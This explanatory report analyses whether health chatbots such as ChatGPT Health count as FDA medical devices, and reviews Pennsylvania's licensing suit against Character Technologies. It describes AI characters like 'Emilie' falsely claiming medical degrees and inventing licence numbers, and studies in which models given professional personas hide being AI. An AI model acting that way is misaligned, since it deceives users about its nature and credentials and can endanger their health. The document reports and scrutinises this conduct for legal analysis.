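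When first asked whether it was a doctor, the Replika character said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Its answer is closer to a coaxed reply than Dr. Jenna's, because the reporter supplied the profession himself.

Kindroid said that a model playing a physician produces a plausible licence number just as it would invent a patient's history, so the company understands why its product makes false credential claims. Replika told Spotlight PA that it had never offered itself as a medical triage service but had "taken measures" in response to valid concerns that the lawsuit raised. The other three companies did not answer questions about safeguards.

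The test was journalism, not a controlled experiment. White does not report how many conversations it included on each site or how often a character declined to give a number. The test shows that the behavior was easy to find on these sites, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

### Credential claims by general-purpose assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when Spotlight PA tried them under the same circumstances. This suggests that a language model doesn't have to claim to be licensed just because a user asks for a doctor. But the article includes few other details about those conversations.

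In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) ran a larger test of a related behavior on sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He asked the models four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge, and recorded whether they acknowledged being an AI in each answer. With no assigned role, or with the role of an AI assistant, they did so in at least 99.8% of answers.

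The rate fell sharply when the system prompt assigned a human profession, to 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. On the first question alone, only 3.8% of the neurosurgeon responses acknowledged being an AI. In one conversation, a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

Diep then changed the neurosurgeon prompt to test whether the models could stay in the role and still be open about what they were. Adding one sentence telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon reduced it to 12.4%, which is a problem for sites that rely on everyone understanding that the characters are fictional.

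A model can fail to mention being an AI without claiming a licence, and Diep did not test closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. The effect of the added sentence also varied, from a drop of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. But the experiment suggests that, for these models, the false biography comes largely from the assigned role. If so, evidence about who wrote that role and what else they told the model is more useful than evidence about who trained the model.

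### The decline in medical disclaimers

Some models also became less likely to say they weren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted statements like "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

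| Model year | Average disclaimer rate | Rates for particular models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% (the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%; GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%; Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%; Claude 3 Opus 7.3%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%; others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%; GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The averages combine widely varying rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The trend's starting point is also based on a single model.

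Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, so a simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

The rate of disclaimers is much higher under a broader definition that includes advice to consult a medical professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the answers gave such advice. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, explicitly or urgently referred the user to a professional in 89% of its answers. The two results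 are compatible because a model can urge someone to see a doctor without stating that it isn't one.

How often a model gives a disclaimer also depends on the type of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a small study of low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers on all 25 text questions and on none of the five with images. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. None of these percentages should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

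The loss of a disclaimer shows little about intent unless the reason is known. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, because the companies do not publish how their safety features work. A model's outputs could look identical whether the company removed "I am not a doctor" because it discouraged people from asking about their health, or the phrase disappeared because graders preferred shorter answers. Only the first reason would be strong evidence of a medical purpose.

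### Whether behavior reveals a purpose

There are four facts that a regulator might establish about a behavior such as naming a likely disease:

- the model can do it;
- the model does it by default, when a user simply asks;
- the maker trained the model to do it, or measured how well it did;
- the maker learned that the model was doing it and left it alone.

Capability is the weakest evidence of intended medical use. Under FDA guidance, activity monitors that measure the body are not devices if nobody specifically intends or markets them for a medical purpose. A monitor's heart rate reading could help a doctor, but this alone doesn't make the monitor a medical device. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a general-purpose model. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a related mismatch in European law, where the rules are based on intended purpose although an AI system's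 practical influence depends on its behavior.

Default behavior is better evidence of intent, because the maker releases the product in that state and every user encounters it. But a default may not reflect a decision about medicine. If a developer trains a model to be helpful on every subject, the model will answer medical questions unless someone makes an exception. The near-zero refusal rates could come from a company that wants to provide diagnosis or from one that never treated medicine as a special case.

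Training and measurement come closer to showing what the maker was trying to achieve. OpenAI's decision to build a health benchmark shows that it cares how its models answer health questions, but not why. Carmakers run crash tests and improve their cars in response, which doesn't mean they intend their cars to crash. An AI company can likewise say that it checks its models' health answers because people will ask about their symptoms anyway, and not checking would be irresponsible.

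The comparison with a carmaker's crash tests is good but incomplete. A carmaker would be delighted if crashes stopped, but an AI company might not be if people stopped asking it about their health. If the company counts more health conversations as a success in its internal plans, it has a medical purpose that a carmaker's crash tests do not suggest. If it would gladly lose those conversations, its testing looks more like ordinary care. Product plans and launch criteria are therefore much more informative about intent than benchmark scores.

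If a company knows about a behavior and does nothing, that knowledge can count as evidence of intent, because the FDA's limit on using such evidence does not apply to most chatbots. A regulator could go further and argue that the behavior becomes a design choice once the company has had a fair chance to remove it and has kept it, even if it began as an accident of training.

There is some evidence that makers can often change these behaviors. One sentence in a prompt made a large difference in Diep's experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a stronger method, used in an offline diagnostic tool for clinicians. The tool's developers did not trust an instruction to stop the model from giving drug doses, so they wrote ordinary code that screens each question before the model receives it. In a test of 21 new questions, the screen refused nine and passed twelve, all correctly. The paper argues that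 developers can test and audit such a refusal, and that it will keep working if the model is replaced.

Still, a narrow tool is much easier to control than a general assistant. A filter that blocks questions about doses would also block nursing students, novelists and parents checking a medicine label. Weissman and colleagues found that instructions alone did not work on the models they tested, even with 48 examples. A company that tried and failed to stop a behavior has not chosen it in the same sense as a company that never tried, though it has chosen to keep selling the product.

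A company can also accept a side effect without intending it. It may keep its model's medical knowledge so that the model can summarise research papers, and regard home diagnosis as an unwelcome consequence. A company's choice not to change its model is most convincing as evidence of intent when the change would sacrifice little of legitimate value. A role-play site would lose almost nothing by stopping its doctor characters from giving Pennsylvania licence numbers to people who describe their symptoms, whereas a general assistant would be much less useful if it could no longer discuss diseases.

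If a developer doesn't stop a behavior, the inference that it chose that behavior is strongest for credential claims. This is a problem for device law, because credential claims only indirectly suggest that software is for diagnosis. Medical output is more direct evidence of what the software does, but the inference is weaker there because a general-purpose developer has many other reasons to keep that ability. Purpose claims, such as offering to diagnose people, may be the most useful evidence for a regulator, because a company can discourage them without removing the model's medical knowledge. None of these tests counted how often models make purpose claims.

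Treating each internal test as evidence of medical intent would also put a cautious company that counts its model's offers to diagnose at greater regulatory risk than one that never checks. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what the company did with the results than to the fact that it ran the test. A company that finds the behavior, tries to reduce it and records what happened has some evidence that it did not want it. If a company could cheaply reduce the behavior but decides not to because users like it, the record of that product decision would be better evidence of intent than any of the model's statements.

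## Disclaimers and general-purpose status as defences

A company whose chatbot names likely diseases can offer the FDA two defences that don't depend on whether the model's words count as the company's own. It can say that it told users the product was not for diagnosis, or that the product is a general-purpose tool that can also answer medical questions. ChatGPT Health is a test case for both. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as a separate health section inside a general chatbot, attached a disclaimer, and within months began merging it into the rest of ChatGPT.

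### What OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is for

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about their own data. Listed uses include understanding test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, planning meals and workouts, and comparing insurance. It adds that the product should "support, not replace, medical care" and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

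That disclaimer covers two of the purposes in the statutory definition of a device, which also includes curing, mitigating and preventing disease. The gap may matter because the launch marketing showed users asking how to relieve symptoms, as Information Age reported, and relieving symptoms is close to mitigation. OpenAI also says that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times, and that their work shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician.

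OpenAI began making Health in ChatGPT generally available to US users on July 23. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can now bring their connected records into any chat because more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the health section. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes the product as it was around the start of December.

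| | January launch | July US launch | Help page, early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A small early group, with a waitlist | US users aged 18 and over | US users; parents can switch it off for linked teenage accounts |
| Where the model can use connected records | Only in the separate health section | Any chat, with permission | Any chat, with permission |
| Updates the user did not ask for | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for example about a new health trend |
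| "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | Included | Missing, though OpenAI says ChatGPT does not replace professionals | Included |

The omission in July probably means little, since the sentence is still on the help page and OpenAI's terms contain a broader version. The unprompted updates matter more. By December a user could also select a lab result and get an explanation without typing a question. OpenAI cannot blame a user's leading question for that kind of output, because the company designed the feature that produces it.

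### How much a disclaimer can prove

Under the intended use regulation, a disclaimer is evidence of intent like any other statement by the company responsible for the labeling. It helps most when the product has an obvious non-medical use and least when the other evidence points to a medical one. If the laser pointer seller writes "for lectures only", people will believe it, because most buyers give lectures. But the maker of the surgeons' gloves denied any medical intent and lost, and a label reading "not for drug use" did not protect the sellers of the cocaine substitute.

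Regulators have good reason to be sceptical of disclaimers, because they are easy to write. A company that wants people to use its chatbot for diagnosis can publish the same disclaimer as a company that doesn't. Regulators get much better evidence of intent from an action that only the second company would take, such as having the model decline by default to name a disease, even if some users leave as a result.

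A disclaimer also has to match the kind of statement it is meant to counter. "I am not a doctor" contradicts a claim about the model's credentials, and "not for diagnosis" contradicts a claim about its purpose. Neither changes the medical content of what the model outputs, such as the name of a disease.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain the company's broadest disclaimer. They state that its services are not intended for the "diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" and make customers responsible for obeying the law if they use the services in medicine. The disclaimer is too broad to reveal much about any particular product. It applies equally to ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for health care organisations, although Information Age described OpenAI's new healthcare features as able to help clinicians make diagnoses.

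The terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare are more specific. Users must exercise independent professional judgment without relying "primarily or solely" on the output, and must not use the product to analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. These conditions closely follow two of the four criteria that decision support software must meet to be excluded from the device definition, so OpenAI's lawyers probably had that exclusion in mind. The terms contain no matching rule for consumers, who could upload photos to ChatGPT Health at launch. No wording could bring the consumer product within the exclusion, which covers only advice to professionals.

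In October 2025, OpenAI also clarified that people could not use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. It told CTV News that this was not a new change to its terms. Ten weeks later, it launched a product that tailors its answers to a user's medical records. OpenAI can say that these answers are information that requires no licence, but the distinction is hard to maintain when someone asks what to do about a test result.

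The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since November 20, 2026 is narrower. It bars customers from building or offering tools that give other people such advice, and from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The second rule is some evidence that OpenAI does not want credential claims, but it applies to customers and doesn't control what the model generates.

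### Missing guardrails as a design choice

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (May 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health's disclaimer cannot exempt it from medical device law. Under that law, they write, any relevant evidence can show intent, including a product's design. They expect people to use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish. If the product has no guardrails to prevent this, they reason, that is an intentional design choice, and symptom-based diagnosis is part of the intended use. One such function would be enough to make the product a medical device, even if its other functions only supported a healthy lifestyle.

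The factual premise needs more support. The advertising mentions no safeguards against misuse, but the product may still have them. The triage test of ChatGPT Health is better evidence because it shows the tool advising on how soon a particular patient needs care, but judging urgency is only part of what a diagnosing doctor does.

A missing guardrail is also not enough to show intention. The laser pointer seller knows that some buyers shine the beam on sore joints and has not fitted anything to stop them, yet few people would say it intends the pointer to treat arthritis. A regulator would still need evidence of why OpenAI left a guardrail out.

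Martin and Peile's point depends on which guardrail they mean. A model that refused to discuss symptoms could not help anyone prepare for an appointment, one of the stated uses, and under the FDA's August 2026 paper excessive refusal would itself count as a fault in a device. A narrower guardrail would let the model discuss symptoms but stop it from telling patients which disease they have. If OpenAI tested and rejected that version, its decision would reveal much more than the lack of a ban on discussing symptoms.

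Martin and Peile make a stronger argument when they point out that the product tailors its output to a user's health records. A general chatbot answers questions about coughs because it answers questions about everything, but OpenAI built the connection to medical records specifically for health. Once the model has a person's test results and medications, it can analyse that patient, which brings it closer to the functions that the FDA oversees. The connection shows that OpenAI made a choice about medicine, though it doesn't prove that the company wants the model to diagnose.

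### The general-purpose defence

The FDA accepts that general-purpose models are generally not intended as medical devices, but this helps ordinary ChatGPT more than a health product. The defence works best if the company never made a decision about medicine and the model learned to name diseases the same way it learned other facts.

The general-purpose defence gets weaker as the company makes choices specific to health. In July OpenAI reported that it uses "dedicated training" to improve health conversations, that GPT-5.6 Sol is its strongest model yet for health, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of challenging health tasks. OpenAI has therefore trained and promoted its general-purpose models partly for health. But health is much broader than diagnosis, and a model can help a patient by, for example, putting a doctor's note into plain language.

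Interpreting lab results is the hardest advertised use to defend, because the statutory exclusion for software that displays test results does not cover interpreting them. Explaining what ferritin measures is education, but explaining why one user's ferritin has fallen over three tests comes close to diagnosis. OpenAI advertises the comparison of new results with old ones.

Merging the health section into ChatGPT should have little effect on whether its functions count as medical devices, because a function that analyses lab results has the same purpose in an ordinary chat as it had in a dedicated section. OpenAI can now say that connected records help with everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for someone with a food allergy, while a critic can say that the company has given its general assistant access to people's medical records.

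People also use general chatbots for health, however the chatbots are labelled. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking about health and wellness in January, and more than 300 million in July. In a *JMIR Mental Health* study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language model users reported using the models for mental health.

These figures show that labels do not control how people use a product, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a disclaimer to keep people safe. They show less about intent, because OpenAI's total counts a question about sleep the same as a request for a diagnosis. But they prove that OpenAI knows about the use, and that knowledge can count as evidence of intent.

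The 70% figure is more informative than the larger numbers because OpenAI acted on it. The company saw where people were asking about their health and made those people's medical records available there.

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (December 2025) defends a different group of products, mental health chatbots. It argues that they offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises without claiming to treat any condition, so the FDA should not regulate them. It contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that count as devices because their makers market them as treatments. The article also objects to the cost of regulation, starting with a registration fee of $11,423 a year, but that objection concerns what the policy should be, not what the statute covers.

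The argument works for a wellness app whose model makes no claims beyond its maker's, and the FDA's wellness policy already protects many such apps. But it assumes that only a company's claims matter, and it leaves out what a chatbot might tell users about itself. It also presents Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, as a success for reducing depressive symptoms by 51%. A company that advertised that result would be claiming to treat depression.

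The Reason article offers little help to ChatGPT either. It stresses that mental health chatbots, unlike ChatGPT and Claude, are designed specifically for sensitive conversations. That design may be a reason to trust them, but it is also evidence of their purpose, which gives the FDA more reason to take an interest in them.

### The November 2025 meeting

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by setting aside "broadly available generative AI tools" and limiting the discussion to devices intended for mental health conditions. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) likewise distinguishes general-purpose products from "AI therapists", which it calls a new kind of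 device.

Bhatt drew this distinction to set an agenda. It doesn't exempt any particular chatbot or settle its status, because a widely available chatbot would still be a device if its maker intended it for therapy. A character called "Therapist" on a general role-play site doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Speakers raised general-purpose chatbots anyway. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleague Ong, a psychology professor, told the committee that people widely use these chatbots for mental health support and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental health tools.

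A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, said the company repeatedly tells users the app cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, thought patients who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed such disclaimers. Tom Maddox, who had questioned the speakers earlier that day, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He suggested regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

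Zuckerman and Maddox were discussing safety, and a warning that fails to protect people can still be an honest statement of the company's intent. But it becomes weaker evidence of that intent if the company knows users ignore it and does nothing else.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026 covers generative devices in more detail. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA paper's principle that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Using a language model, even a general-purpose one, therefore neither makes a product a medical device nor exempts it from device law.

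The FDA's discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for many developers and quotes the FDA's remark that some or all of the generative functions now used in health care "may not be functions that are the focus of" its device oversight.

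The FDA asks how to assess the risk of a function that is already a device, and proposes one scale for how independently the function acts and another for the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The first scale starts with information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a heart disease risk score. Next comes output that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care, and then software that acts under supervision or alone. In the paper's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information.

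Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personalised or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

The FDA applies similar reasoning to the phrase "talk to your doctor", though accounts of its paper differ on how firmly. Innolitics reports that adding the phrase does not make a directive output less directive, while Hall Render reports only that it "may not". Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is still considering the question. Since the FDA's paper is a request for views, the more cautious accounts are safer to rely on.

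Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that begins a conversation with general information and becomes increasingly directive. The FDA is therefore looking at how risk develops over a realistic conversation. It is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

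All of this concerns risk, so directive output does not by itself make a general chatbot a device. But if the FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, it is unlikely to let a disclaimer alone determine what the product is for. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have treated their tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if the output could foreseeably direct a patient towards a specific clinical action.

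FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. FDA says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. Lenz (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) thinks the paper's ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

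The comment period closed on October 19. The docket attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports the two scales but asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for functions outside the statutory definition.

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance took years to follow. A search in December 2026 found no FDA guidance or decision on the subject since comments closed, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview. This fairly describes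 the agency's practice so far, but neither the November meeting nor the August paper exempted them.

### When the model contradicts the disclaimer

Suppose a user of ChatGPT Health connects her lab records and asks why she is tired. The model replies that she has iron-deficiency anaemia, should start taking iron tablets tonight and should talk to her doctor. This reply is specific, personal and directive, and the advice to talk to a doctor does little to change that.

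The reply conflicts with OpenAI's disclaimer but doesn't prove that the disclaimer was insincere, because a company can build software that behaves in ways it didn't intend. If such replies are rare, the disclaimer is still reasonable evidence of what OpenAI meant. If the model gives them whenever a user asks a plain question, the disclaimer no longer describes the product people are using, and OpenAI would need to show that it had tried to prevent these replies.

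A model's claim about its purpose may weaken a disclaimer defence more than the diagnosis itself does. If a user mentions the disclaimer and the model replies that it can diagnose her anyway, she will probably believe the reply, because it answers her directly, while the disclaimer is on a help page she may never have opened. Air Canada lost in similar circumstances in *Moffatt*, but the case is a better guide to who pays when a company's statements conflict than to what the company intended.

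The general-purpose defence is less vulnerable to this kind of contradiction. A general model will offer to help with almost anything, so an offer to diagnose is weak evidence that its maker intended it for medical use. The company weakens the defence more by adding medical records, health training and suggested health questions. The defence is also weaker if the model regularly names a disease and a treatment, unprompted, in conversations about tiredness.

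A company that uses both defences has to make them consistent, because it cannot easily claim that it never thought about medicine while pointing to a disclaimer that shows it foresaw diagnosis. A more believable account is that it foresaw the use, did not want it and took steps to prevent it. For ChatGPT Health, OpenAI could support that account by showing how the model responds when a user who has connected her medical records asks what is wrong with her. OpenAI probably already knows how the model responds, since it says that physicians tested the product extensively before its July release.

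## Claiming to be a clinician: licensing law and the Pennsylvania case

State licensing laws commonly forbid unlicensed people to hold themselves out as doctors, which means presenting themselves as authorised to practise. Because the false claim is itself the offence under such a law, a state medical board can often act without establishing what a chatbot is for. The FDA has to establish that before it can regulate the chatbot, and it could use the claim only as evidence that somebody intended the software for diagnosis or treatment.

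### One claim under two laws

Suppose a companion character tells a user that it is a paediatrician licensed in Ohio, then spends the evening discussing recipes. A medical board could object to the claimed licence, but the FDA would have almost no basis to act, because the character never offered to do anything medical.

An app that names a likely disease while denying that it is a doctor is in the opposite position. A charge of holding out would fail, but the app could still be a device. (A board might argue that the app is practising medicine, but that is a harder charge to prove than a false title.)

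The two violations also require different fixes, so a medical licence would not help a company whose software is an unauthorised device, and FDA clearance would not entitle the software to call itself a doctor.

Licensing law and medical device regulation come closest to overlapping when an AI model claims a credential after a user describes symptoms, which is roughly what happened in Pennsylvania. "I am a psychiatrist" means more to someone who has just said he feels empty and tired than to someone asking for a recipe.

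### What the investigator did

The Pennsylvania Department of State filed a complaint on May 1, 2026, on behalf of its State Board of Medicine. According to the complaint, an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address. He created a character through which to talk to others, then searched the site for "psychiatry." The search returned many characters, and he picked one called Emilie. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17.

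After he described his symptoms and Emilie offered an assessment, he asked about its credentials. Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be fully registered in psychiatry with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave an invalid licence number, PS306189.

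Some accounts overstate what Emilie claimed. Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) says Emilie stated that it was authorised to prescribe medication. In the complaint, Emilie only agrees that it could assess whether medication might help.

### The two provisions

Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act. One provision, 63 P.S. 422.10, lists four things that only a medical doctor may do:

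1. practise medicine and surgery;
2. purport to practise it;
3. hold forth as authorised to practise it by using a title, such as "physician";
4. hold forth as authorised to practise it in any other way.

The other provision, 63 P.S. 422.38, makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or to "attempt to offer" to practise it, without a licence. It allows the board to seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must bar the offender from practising until they obtain a licence.

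The complaint has a single count, and its most specific charges concern Emilie's claimed status rather than the care it gave. The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that using the title "psychiatrist" and giving a false licence number were each unauthorised practice. On that theory, the state doesn't have to prove that a conversation about feeling tired amounts to psychiatry. Cooley concludes that a violation appears easy to prove, since a platform can break the law without delivering care in the traditional sense.

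The company has one textual argument. Section 422.10 lists practising medicine and holding forth separately, which suggests that they are different things, and the injunction in section 422.38 is for unlawful "practice". But the complaint treats the whole list as a definition of unauthorised practice. If a court rejected that reading, the state would have to rely more heavily on Emilie's offer of an assessment, which looks like an attempt to offer to practise.

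Neither route requires a finding about intended use. Rachel Sher, a lawyer at the firm Manatt, said the court would have to decide whether the chatbot is intended to give medical advice or only general guidance (Payne, 2026, *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*). That question would be central in an FDA case, but a Pennsylvania judge could rule on the licence number without deciding it.

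### What the state wants the court to order

The petition contains only a request for a court order that Character Technologies cease and desist from the unlawful practice of medicine, with no claim for damages. When Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced the suit, it said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued, but the petition contains no such request.

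It is unclear what the company would have to change to comply. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) says the state is trying to stop the company from providing characters that "purport to be health care professionals". But the state uses those words to describe the site, not the conduct it wants the court to prohibit. A narrow order might require Character Technologies to stop its characters from claiming real licences, while a broad one could require it to remove every doctor on the platform, including those in stories that nobody would mistake for medical care.

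### How Emilie's words become the company's

The Act applies to persons, so Emilie cannot be the defendant. Athni (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that the state sued only Character Technologies, not the character's creator. The complaint explains that users create characters on the site but does not mention who created Emilie.

Pennsylvania connects Character Technologies to the character's claim to be a doctor in two ways, without choosing between them. In one paragraph, it alleges that the company practises medicine unlawfully "by allowing" a character that holds itself out as a doctor to talk to the public. In another, it alleges that the company engages in unauthorised practice "through the use of" its AI system. The state adds that the company holds no medical licence.

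These are different theories. The first resembles a case against a clinic owner who lets an impostor see patients, in which it would normally matter whether the owner knew. The complaint doesn't allege that anybody at Character Technologies knew about Emilie. The number of interactions and the ease of finding the character suggest that the company could have known, but the site has eighteen million characters, so this doesn't show that it did.

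The second theory treats the model as the company's instrument, so what the company knew about Emilie matters less. It also fits the facts better, because Emilie's seven-word public description does not include Imperial College, Philadelphia or a licence number. Unless the creator supplied those details somewhere else, the company's model made them up.

Randi Seigel, another Manatt lawyer, sees it differently. She told Payne that the AI tool isn't pretending to practise medicine and that a user-generated character is offering itself as a provider, which raises the question of how far a developer must police what its users do. Her argument fits the title "Doctor of psychiatry", which a user probably typed, but it fits the licence number poorly. A court could reasonably hold the company responsible only for the licence number, and the state would still win, because either claim is enough under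 the state's reading of the Act.

### Fiction and disclaimers

Besides calling its characters fictional, Character Technologies told Payne that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer reminding users that the character is not a real person and to treat everything it says as fiction. According to Dechert, the company also argues that a user who has been told this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on a character's information.

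The argument about reliance is much less useful here than it would be in a suit for damages by a patient who followed bad advice. Section 422.38 doesn't require the board to show injury, and the investigator doesn't claim to have believed Emilie.

The fiction argument is more serious. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't hold himself out as a surgeon, even if his character recites a licence number, because the audience knows the show is fiction. The investigator was using a site made for role-play, where he had set up a character for himself and chosen a partner whose description cast him as her patient. The company could argue that his question about Pennsylvania was part of the scene and that Emilie answered in character.

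But a chatbot user, unlike someone watching a television surgeon, can ask whether the character is really licensed, and may be trying to find out what is true outside the fiction. A model that answers with a state and a license number presents the license as real, which contradicts the disclaimer in the same window. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced such disclaimers get through to users, who often bring their symptoms to AI models much as they do to search engines.

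A platform can reduce the problem by having its characters drop the role when a user sincerely asks about credentials. Sincerity is hard to detect, so a cautious company would probably have them drop it whenever a user asks. This would interrupt some fictional medical role-play, which seems a minor drawback.

Character Technologies may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Cohen, a commentator quoted by TechTarget, predicted that the company would use it. Whether it works would again depend on who wrote the words, because the protection fits what a user typed into Emilie's profile much better than what the model generated. The company could also raise the unsettled question of whether a model's output is protected speech.

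### The bankruptcy and the sale

A search in December 2026 found no ruling in the Pennsylvania case, but it did not include the court's docket. What happens to the case may now depend on the company's finances.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of states filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the notice cited the Pennsylvania action and reported that several states' investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The states had tried and failed to settle these issues with the company before the filing. They wanted any buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as doctors, therapists or attorneys, among other conditions.

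Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the form contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions the states had set. By late November the public argument had moved to privacy. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states, including Pennsylvania, and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data.

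The company announced the result of the auction on December 2 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31. Existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. The announcement commits the buyer to "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't mention characters that claim to be doctors.

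Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company. Federal law makes an exception when a government is enforcing its police or regulatory powers and isn't trying to collect money. A medical board's suit seeking only an injunction seems likely to qualify. The same December search found no decision on whether the exception applies to Pennsylvania's suit.

The sale threatens the case more than the pause does. The state asked only for an order telling Character Technologies to stop, and a company that no longer runs the site has nothing to stop. The court may therefore never decide whether a company holds itself out as a doctor when its model claims to be one.

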